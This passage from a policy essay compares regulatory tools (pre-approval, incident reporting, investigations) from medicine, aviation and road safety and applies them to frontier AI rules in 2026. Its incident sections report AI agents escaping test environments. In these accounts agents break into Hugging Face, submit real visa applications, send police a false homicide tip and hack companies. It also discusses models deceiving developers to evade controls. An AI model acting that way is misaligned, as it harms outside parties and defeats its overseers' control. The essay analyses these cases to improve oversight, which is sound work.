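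The length of the delay depends partly on which evidence the regulator wants. Thirty days is enough for benchmarks and red-teaming but not for a trial like that of Hong and colleagues, which took eight weeks in the laboratory alone. Developers could shorten the wait by testing during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes. A longer official review does not guarantee safety. Downing and colleagues found that drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many later safety events as the others, perhaps because easier applications went through faster.

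Approval could also concentrate the industry, since large companies can afford the tests and small ones may not be able to. Most proposals exempt small developers. Hassabis's plan would cover only models above certain benchmark scores, and Anthropic's framework would cover only the largest companies. *Certified Safe* describes the small number of frontier developers as an advantage because a regulator can keep track of them. Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms. Regulators could come to rely on the concentration that critics want to avoid.

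The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this argument further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that governments can keep dangerous abilities in a few hands for long, since the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling. They think that trying to do so would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few models with shared weaknesses. They favour resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. For example, email filters and safer browsers work against AI-written phishing whichever model wrote the message.

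Their argument is strong against a permanent restriction on who may build capable models, but weaker against a review of 30 or 60 days, which doesn't need to keep an ability scarce for long. A short review can support resilience if hospitals and software companies learn from the results what to defend against before everyone has the model. Resilience also depends on being able to recover, and the harms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model are a problem because some sectors never recover.

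### What a veto adds to weak tests

Even a regulator with poor tests can refuse to decide until it receives better information. Carpenter and Ezell attribute much of the FDA's influence over how companies run trials to this power. When a company expects the regulator to demand more proof than the company would demand of itself, it tests more and follows the regulator's methods more closely. It also has a reason not to mislead the regulator about one drug, since doing so could slow down the next. The AI Now Institute makes the related point that a large company can budget for fines, but it earns nothing from a product that is refused approval.

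Approval can also supply the label that general-purpose models lack. The deployment card in *Certified Safe* would record the conditions under which the regulator had judged a model safe. An investigator with an incident report could then check whether the deployer had kept to those conditions, as the FDA did with Ocaliva's weekly dose. The test results would provide a baseline for judging the model's later behaviour. This requires only that the regulator keep the records and make the developer identify the version tested, even if the tests cannot predict every harm.

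A regulator has less leverage over a company once it has granted approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had made 85 commitments to study these drugs further, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 (31%). AI developers release major models far more often than drug companies launch new drugs, so a regulator could make each approval depend on whether the developer had delivered the data it promised for the last model. This would not help with models used only internally unless the rules also covered internal use. The regulator could not recall the files of an open-weight model, but it could still hold up the developer's next release.

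## Incident reports in medicine, aviation and road safety

Incident reports can reach a regulator within days, long before a company finishes the follow-up studies it promised, but nobody knows how many similar events went unnoticed or unreported. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) nevertheless calls a reporting system "a critical first step" towards using data to judge AI rules, and cites precedents from transport and cybersecurity.

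### Four American reporting systems

The FDA runs two of the largest incident-reporting systems. Its drug database, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, takes reports of suspected side effects from anyone. Reporting is voluntary for American doctors and patients, but manufacturers must forward what they learn, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and not on the drug's label. Nobody has to prove that the drug caused the reaction.

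The second database covers medical devices, from hip implants to software that reads scans. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of these mandatory reports. The FDA therefore depends mostly on the company that sells a device for information about it.

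Aviation has a voluntary incident reporting system. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew and air traffic control misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but there was no mechanism for sharing the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021). The FAA and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976 to fill that gap.

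The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA receives the reports and removes the names. Anyone may report an actual or potential safety problem, and most reports come from pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. Pilots who unintentionally broke a rule have a personal reason to report. According to NASA, the FAA waives the penalty if they report within ten days and have no proven violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes those reports on with the names attached. According to *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, NASA generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total.

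The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, instead makes reporting compulsory. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required named companies, currently 106, to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. Crashes are covered if the system was on within 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the deadlines. Companies have five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving, they must also report tow-aways within five days and many crashes with only property damage by the middle of the next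 month.

The five days start when the company hears of a crash, even through an unverified allegation, because NHTSA wants reports while the evidence is fresh. The agency expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year. It says the driver-assistance reports have informed "numerous" investigations. Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* reported that NHTSA had used the data to investigate six companies' crashes by the end of 2024. Donald Trump's transition team was then considering a proposal to repeal the order. NHTSA instead cut it back in 2025 and now plans to make it a permanent regulation.

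The order is easy to follow because a crash is a clear trigger, but that trigger also limits what gets reported. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Some cars had blocked ambulances. The order doesn't require a report when a car blocks an ambulance without crashing. Whoever drafts a similar rule for AI has to choose triggers before knowing how the product will fail.

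The reports are also a poor basis for comparing companies. Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes that companies had reported by the end of 2024, but it also had more cars with driver assistance on the road than its rivals and collected more crash data from them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain. AI developers could differ in the same way. A developer that searches its logs for harm would have more to report than one that doesn't, and the developer of an open-weight model might have almost nothing to report.

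### How much goes unreported

Estimating how many events a reporting system misses requires a second, more thorough count. Hazell and Shakir, in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), collected 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official system. The median estimate was that 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

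The spread in under-reporting rates causes more trouble than the median. If every system missed exactly 94% of reactions, regulators could multiply each count by about 17. But within the middle range of estimates, 60 reports could represent anywhere from about 330 to 3,000 reactions. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, published in 2026, still calls the extent of under-reporting unknown and uses a 2006 estimate that 5–10% of reactions are reported.

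Even serious drug reactions often go unreported. Across 19 studies of specific severe reactions to specific drugs, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 85% were not reported. In Canada, doctors reported only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. More recent data from China are a little more encouraging. In *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions*, staff who actively looked for reactions to cancer drugs found 160, compared with 50 from ordinary reports over the same period, and found them 6.5 days earlier on average. The gap was much narrower for severe reactions (20 against 15) than for mild ones (95 against 15).

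A legal duty to report helps little if it falls on many people who don't know about it. German doctors must report suspected reactions under their professional code, but a survey cited in *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* found that only 43% of general practitioners knew this. By contrast, Wei and Heim describe a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA. Trained staff are present at both ends of a flight, a collision often leaves marks on the aircraft, and at least ten other sources supplemented the main reporting channel. Bad advice from a chatbot is more like a mild drug reaction than a bird strike, because it may leave no trace and the only witness may not realise that anything went wrong.

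Many submitted reports lack details that investigators need. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* found that 30% of the information was complete in the American and Canadian databases, 40% in the British one and 51% in the Danish one. In a report about an AI model, the equivalent of the dose in the Ocaliva reports would be the model's version, its task, the deployer's instructions and the tools it could use, most of which a user can't see.

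*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 429 reports about medical devices that contain AI. It judged 108 (25%) to be potentially related to the AI and found that another 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell. These devices had a stated medical purpose and a known manufacturer with a legal duty to report. Even so, people filing reports often described what happened to the device or the patient, which doesn't show whether the software's judgement was at fault. The same form would probably work worse for a general-purpose model.

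### Finding a signal without a denominator

Drug reports don't show how many people took the drug, so regulators compare one drug's reports with those about other drugs, a method called disproportionality analysis. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about drug X and 20,000 about all other drugs, and a reviewer wants to know whether drug X might cause liver failure.

| | Liver failure | Any other event | All reports | Share with liver failure |
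|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 40 | 960 | 1,000 | 4% |
| All other drugs | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 | 1% |

Liver failure makes up 4% of the reports on drug X and 1% of the reports on other drugs, so the proportional reporting ratio is 4. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.9 to 5.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio of at least 2, with three or more cases, as worth a closer look. General under-reporting has little effect on the ratio. If doctors report only one event in twenty for every drug, all the counts shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays the same.

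The result is a signal and doesn't show how often drug X causes liver failure, because the 1,000 are reports, not patients. The table would look the same if 4% of 10,000 patients had liver failure and doctors reported one case in ten, or if 0.002% of two million patients had it and doctors reported every case. The ratio also depends on how many other reports there are about drug X. With 3,960 instead of 960, the same 40 cases would give a ratio of 1.

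Reporting habits can create a signal or hide one. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, a study of common painkillers, lists several ways this happens. One is the notoriety effect, in which a newly identified problem attracts more reports. If news coverage doubled the liver reports on drug X to 80, the ratio would rise from 4 to 7.7 with no increase in illness. Another is masking, in which reports about other drugs hide a signal. If the comparison group gained a single drug with 600 liver cases among 1,000 reports, the original ratio for drug X would fall to 1.05. Reports also tend to rise just after a drug's launch and then decline, a pattern called the Weber effect. *Comparative Analysis of Neuropsychiatric Adverse Reactions Associated with Remdesivir and Nirmatrelvir/Ritonavir* therefore treats such findings as exploratory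 and does not use them to judge cause. Regulators then check a signal against better evidence, such as linked health records that show how many people were exposed.

The arithmetic is meaningful only if each report names the right product and uses a standard code for the event, and if the database also holds reports on comparable products. Drug reports mostly meet these conditions, since drugs have registered names and reviewers code symptoms with a shared medical dictionary. Chatbot reports meet none of them reliably. A user may know the app's name but not which model it was running that day. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and researchers have not agreed on categories either, so one person may report as "bad medical advice" what another reports as a "made-up fact".

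Comparators are the hardest to supply. The AI Incident Database, a public collection maintained by volunteers and researchers, includes patrol robots used to drive away homeless people and a helpline chatbot that told people with eating disorders to diet. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that such databases cover many industries and lack investigators like aviation's. The share of these reports that involve diet advice would be little help in judging whether one chatbot is more dangerous than another. Simple counts don't help either, because a system can have more reports because it is more harmful or because it is more widely used, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains. It proposes estimating exposure and harm separately.

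A developer could get closer to the drug method by comparing successive versions of the same chatbot. The users and the reporting form would be much the same, and the developer could attach the version to each report automatically. Publicity around a launch would still distort the comparison, and with a new version every few months, each might spend much of its time in use in the early period when report numbers are high.

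### What nine industries chose

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare) to see which arrangements might suit AI. They picked industries with well-established systems, so their cases are better evidence of how to build a reporting system than of how often attempts to build one fail. They did not weigh the costs of reporting against the benefits.

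A central choice is whether a regulator should receive the reports. A regulator can order a company to act, but people may not confess mistakes to someone who can punish them, and an agency may not want reports that reflect badly on its own work. A neutral host such as NASA gets more candid reports but cannot order changes. Systems that try to serve both learning and punishment are rare, so Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each.

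A neutral host does not guarantee that a reporting system will succeed. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system and had NASA run it, but only 23 of 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they found it ineffective. It isn't clear from this count how much rail traffic those 23 carry, but participation was poor for a design that had worked so well elsewhere. AI may be closer to rail than to aviation. Wei and Heim point to fierce competition between developers and their reluctance to share technical details. Labour unions also helped run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, and the AI industry has almost no unions.

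Compulsory reporting removes the need to persuade companies to join. It usually covers deaths, serious injuries and other severe events, and it can change behaviour as well as supply information. A 2023 study by Kesari, cited by Wei and Heim, found that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average when US states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

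Car manufacturers similarly exploited unclear NHTSA rules about which documents they had to hand over. Some denied that defects existed or gave misleading answers, and one later recalled vehicles for a problem it had denied was a safety issue. NHTSA's current order defines a crash as a physical impact, which leaves less room for interpretation. AI harms such as manipulation or discrimination have no equally simple test, so a duty to report "serious" ones would leave much of the decision to the company.

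Near misses are far more common than harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. The two flights near Dulles show how informative a single near miss can be. But NHTSA refused to require near-miss reports because of the burden on companies, and the burden could be much greater for AI. A user who spots a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer and ignores it has had a near miss, and this could happen thousands of times a day. A supervisor with limited staff, like the one Cebrian and colleagues simulated, would need to sort or sample such reports. Most industries keep near-miss reporting voluntary and free of penalties, and Wei and Heim favour the same protection for AI.

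The number of reports a regulator receives also depends on whom people tell. In a European Commission survey, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. For AI, the deployer would usually hear first, for example the company whose customer-service chatbot went wrong. A regulator that relied on direct reports from the public would miss most complaints, so deployers would have to pass them on.

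Secrecy encourages reports but makes them harder to use. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. Complete anonymity, however, prevents investigators from asking follow-up questions. As a compromise, NASA keeps the reporter's name while its analysts work on the report, then removes it. Companies have a weaker claim to this protection than individuals do. NHTSA publishes companies' crash reports every month, though for years the FDA let some device makers file malfunction reports out of public view. NHTSA still lets companies request confidentiality for three items: the account of what happened, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the version of the automation software. The agency can see all three, but outside researchers may not be able to, and without the software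 version they can't tell whether an update made the cars safer.

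## Incident reporting rules for frontier AI

A crash gives car companies a clear trigger for a report. Frontier models have no equally obvious trigger, and lawmakers have mostly chosen deaths, injuries and very large losses. But the events that alarmed governments in 2026 usually hurt no one. In these events, AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) left their developers' test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

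In July 2025, according to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. California has since begun requiring them, and New York and Illinois will do so in January 2027. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) found no federal law that clearly requires a company to report an AI breakout. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in July 2026 to improve how AI incidents are tracked. In October, the White House told companies to report AI incidents.

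### Triggers, deadlines and penalties

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | White House demand (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury after theft of a model's weights or loss of control; a catastrophe; some deception of the developer | Essentially the same as California's | Security incidents involving a company's models |
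| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Immediately |
| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Federal government, by a process still in preparation |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None stated |
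| Near misses | Only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident | Only deception that raises the risk of catastrophe | As in California | Not specified |
| Events in training or testing | Disputed | Yes, if they meet the trigger | As in California | Yes; incidents in testing prompted the demand |

The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets fixed deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. Developers must report a death or an infrastructure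 disruption even if they only reasonably suspect that the model caused it. The first report can be incomplete as long as the developer records what is missing.

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident." The first two are someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights and a developer losing control of a model, if either results in injury or death. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of such a catastrophe. This last kind is the only one that can apply when nobody has been harmed, and it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

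The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a wider reporting trigger than California's. It would have covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of large-scale harm. New York later moved to California's approach but kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which Illinois has also chosen.

The penalties differ far more than the reporting triggers. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, puts the EU ceiling for high-risk systems at 3% of turnover, and the AI Act sets the same ceiling for general-purpose models. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

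The White House demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for AI.) The force called notification a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, adds that the force said it would not tolerate late reports and expected companies to cooperate with law enforcement.

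This probably does not amount to a legal duty. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that, in an interview a week later, Clayton cited the Anthropic case as a reason the force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that reporting was not yet mandatory. The force's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. Its vice chair, the Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, promised on 4 November to publish, within a week or two, all the laws that apply to AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. On 3 December, the Justice Department issued a memo on how existing law applies to companies that use AI. Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026) reports that the department will prosecute misconduct but does not intend to be a "general regulator" of the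 technology.

Six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. It commits them to internal controls and outside audits, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies have promised to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent oversight board to meet by 31 January, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Auditors with access to a company's logs might find incidents that the company had not reported.

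### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. OpenAI revealed five days later that the agents were its own, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements in the United States.

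California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Nobody died or was injured, so two of the threshold's four clauses could not apply, and the other two require a catastrophe or evidence that one has become materially more likely. New York's 2025 wording might have covered the breach, because the agents did something no user had asked for, but the wording that takes effect in January probably would not. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the reporting threshold in any of the three states.

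OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks, and the breach killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Fischer and Presta therefore consider the duty unclear, whereas *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

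The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes a test meant to be contained and affects real systems. The exemption is hard to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, but it could cover the unreleased model. A developer would have a better argument for not reporting a breakout that involved only unreleased models.

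In October the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. No other authority whose rules might have applied both received a formal notice and acted on it, which counts in favour of the EU's broader trigger. But this depended on OpenAI choosing to report despite the legal doubt. GovAI also points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

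### The visa forms and the definition of a control incident

In another test, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It sent one visa application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic informed the department on 8 October and published a report the next day, which prompted the White House demand.

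A government website received 20 applications in the names of people who had not applied. None of the existing laws clearly covers this incident, because nobody was hurt, nobody broke into a system, and the model was still being tested.

On 16 October, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance that fits the case better. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents. The National Law Review sets out its two main definitions. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a reasonably foreseeable or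 imminent risk of it.

In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its data is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a control incident counts even if nobody outside the developer is affected, and he thinks the visa forms look very much like one. The guidance gives unauthorised communication with outside parties as an example of a control incident. The Hugging Face breach would be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident.

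"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page, the guidance treats its action as instructed, so the attack is not primarily a control incident. A model that departs from its task needs a different repair from one that somebody has hijacked, but this distinction is an awkward trigger for a report because a developer may need days or weeks to find out whether hidden commands were involved. NHTSA's crash order avoids this problem by applying regardless of cause. A compulsory rule for AI could likewise require a report whenever an agent crosses a boundary and leave the cause to be determined later.

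The guidance also tells developers what evidence to keep, including the model's weights, logs that an agent cannot alter, records of its reasoning and the actions its controls rejected. A developer that kept all this could identify the exact version of the model and reconstruct what happened. Many drug and device reports are weaker because they lack this kind of information.

Once a company has made any reports the law requires, the guidance encourages it to share control incidents and near misses with the NSA and with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI is a weak recipient because it has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently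 been asked to report informally to the White House. Companies may not trust an intelligence agency and an office close to the White House with their reports the way pilots trust NASA with theirs.

Another disclosure from Anthropic shows a limit of all the deadlines. In July one of its models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. California's 15 days run from discovery, so a company could find an incident after two months, report it within two weeks and still be on time. A shorter deadline would not have helped the police much, because they needed Anthropic to notice sooner. That depends on how closely developers monitor their tests. The guidance recommends real-time monitoring and "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent leaves its boundary,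 but does not require either.

### What a better system would collect

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems, from drug safety to data breaches. They propose requiring AI developers to report a short list of severe events, while letting deployers and users report anything else voluntarily. They argue that a long compulsory list would overwhelm an agency with minor or inconsistent reports. The government would review the list regularly and extend it as new harms emerged, as California did when it extended its data-breach law to cover biometric data.

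Gailmard and colleagues would use existing agencies where possible. Failures in AI medical devices would be reported to the FDA and those in aircraft to the aviation system, with a central office or interagency team to connect them. Outside researchers could access anonymised data. Gailmard and colleagues cite RADAR, a partnership between academics and regulators founded in 1998, which found some adverse reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants faster than the FDA did alone.

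They also start with a narrow list, but unlike California's, it describes severe events by what happened rather than by how many people were hurt. Their examples are safety-critical failures, emergent malicious behaviour and security breaches. The Hugging Face breach would be on their list, although it falls below California's threshold. A short list of this kind can still lead to a report before anyone dies.

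Two of GovAI's seven recommendations would widen the duty to report, one to near misses and the other to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Drug law offers a precedent for reporting incidents during testing. A company running a clinical trial must tell the FDA within 15 days about a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, and within seven if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. The case for covering tests is even stronger for AI agents, which can harm people outside the test in a way that an experimental drug cannot.

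The other five recommendations concern the evidence and what regulators do with it. GovAI wants independent investigations of serious enough incidents and near misses, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules on which data developers must keep. It also suggests trying out safe harbours, which legally protect those who report early and candidly. Finally, it wants developers to be required to plan how to fix failures, with follow-up to check that they did and to share the lessons across the industry. The Hugging Face case supports the recommendation on tracing, since for five days the public knew that an AI agent had attacked the company but not whose it was.

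Gailmard and colleagues want a narrow reporting duty at first, whereas GovAI would also require developers to report near misses. GovAI's plan could produce far too many reports. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a week and its controls block an attempt to cross a boundary in one task in a thousand. That gives 1,000 possible near misses a week, compared with 42 reports a month for the overloaded supervisor in Cebrian and colleagues' simulation. The developer could instead submit a regular count, with full details of the most serious cases and a random sample of the rest. It also knows how many tasks its agents ran, so it could turn the count into a rate. Gailmard and colleagues say the lack of such base rates limits their own proposal, but they are easy to get for a company's internal tests.

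They acknowledge that reports are useful only if people can recognise a reportable event, and that focusing on a few severe events could draw attention to more speculative harms. Neither proposal would do much to help a job applicant who never learns that a model rejected her. A developer might see in its logs that an agent broke into a server, but an unfair rejection looks like any other output.

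### Protecting companies that report

A good incident report is also useful evidence against the company that wrote it. Hoefer explains that it may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Companies' lawyers may therefore prefer short, late reports. Gailmard and colleagues propose shielding companies from punitive enforcement if they report promptly and openly and have not been wilfully negligent or guilty of misconduct. The earlier finding by Figueroa and colleagues that the prospect of fines can discourage firms from looking for harm at all also supports such protection.

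The older reporting systems offer only limited precedent for protecting AI developers. In Gailmard and colleagues' comparison, protection goes mostly to individuals who report voluntarily, such as doctors and pilots. Vaccine manufacturers are the exception because they also have protection against civil claims, but Congress paired that protection with a public fund to compensate people injured by vaccines. AI has no such fund. Companies that must report data breaches in California get no protection from liability.

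Supporters of liability argue that it gives companies a reason to prevent breakouts. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 September several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Clayton has also said of agents that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

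Existing law makes that hard to enforce. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta note that when an agent acts on its own, there is no clear person to hold responsible, and that companies mostly bear no responsibility for breakouts. A safe harbour from penalties that rarely apply gives developers little reason to report. It would be a stronger incentive if Congress adopted the senators' proposal, because companies would then have something to lose by staying silent.

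In November, the task force's position mainly concerned the victims of attacks. On 12 November it discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could report AI-driven attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force urged regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. The statement he quotes refers to organisations that until recently "had reasonable protections in place".

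The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, instead reports that the force asked agencies to limit liability for 12 months, with a possible extension, to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. The quoted wording fits the victims better than AI companies, and CNA describes Michael's work on reporting standards for AI developers as a separate item at the same meeting. The evidence is not clear enough to read the November position as a safe harbour for developers.

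Relief for victims is easier to defend. Hugging Face announced the July breach before OpenAI did, so companies under attack can reveal incidents that a developer has missed or kept quiet. They also didn't build the agent. But relief could hurt their customers. If AI only exposed a bank's poor security, for example, the bank's customers may lose a regulator's help. A time limit and a requirement that the company had reasonable protections would reduce that harm. A 2015 law already protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but CNA reported that it was due to expire in December.

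Aviation's penalty waiver covers prompt reports but not accidents or crimes, and the same dividing line could work for AI developers. It would protect a developer that promptly reported an agent's failed attempt to leave a test, but not one whose agent had broken into another company. The visa forms case falls somewhere in between, since the model reached a real system but did little damage. In such a case, a regulator could bar the report's contents from use in court and still let the injured party sue on other evidence. This would reduce accountability, though by less than full immunity would, and regulators have the most to gain from candour about near misses.

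### Reports filed so far

There seems to be no public count of the reports filed under any of these rules. The clearest known filing under a reporting law is OpenAI's notice to the AI Office about Hugging Face. Anthropic notified the State Department and the Philadelphia police as affected organisations. OpenAI also told the Australian government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, but it waited a month after discovering the breach and wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings sooner.

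GovAI observes that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own announcements. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during another lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The case also leaves open whether the developer or the lab running the test should report such an incident.

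California should produce the first official figures. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. Given the state's threshold, the number could well be zero even if every breakout of 2026 took place.

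## Investigations of single failures and the problem of cause

An investigation reconstructs one failure in enough detail to show what led to it and what might have prevented it, which even a complete count of incidents can't do. One case can't show how common a failure is, but it can reveal a defect that every copy of a product shares. Aviation regulators have grounded whole fleets after one or two crashes for this reason. Copies of an AI model are even more alike than aircraft, so explaining one copy's failure should reveal a lot about the others, as long as investigators can separate the model's role from that of the software and people around it.

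### How an accident board works

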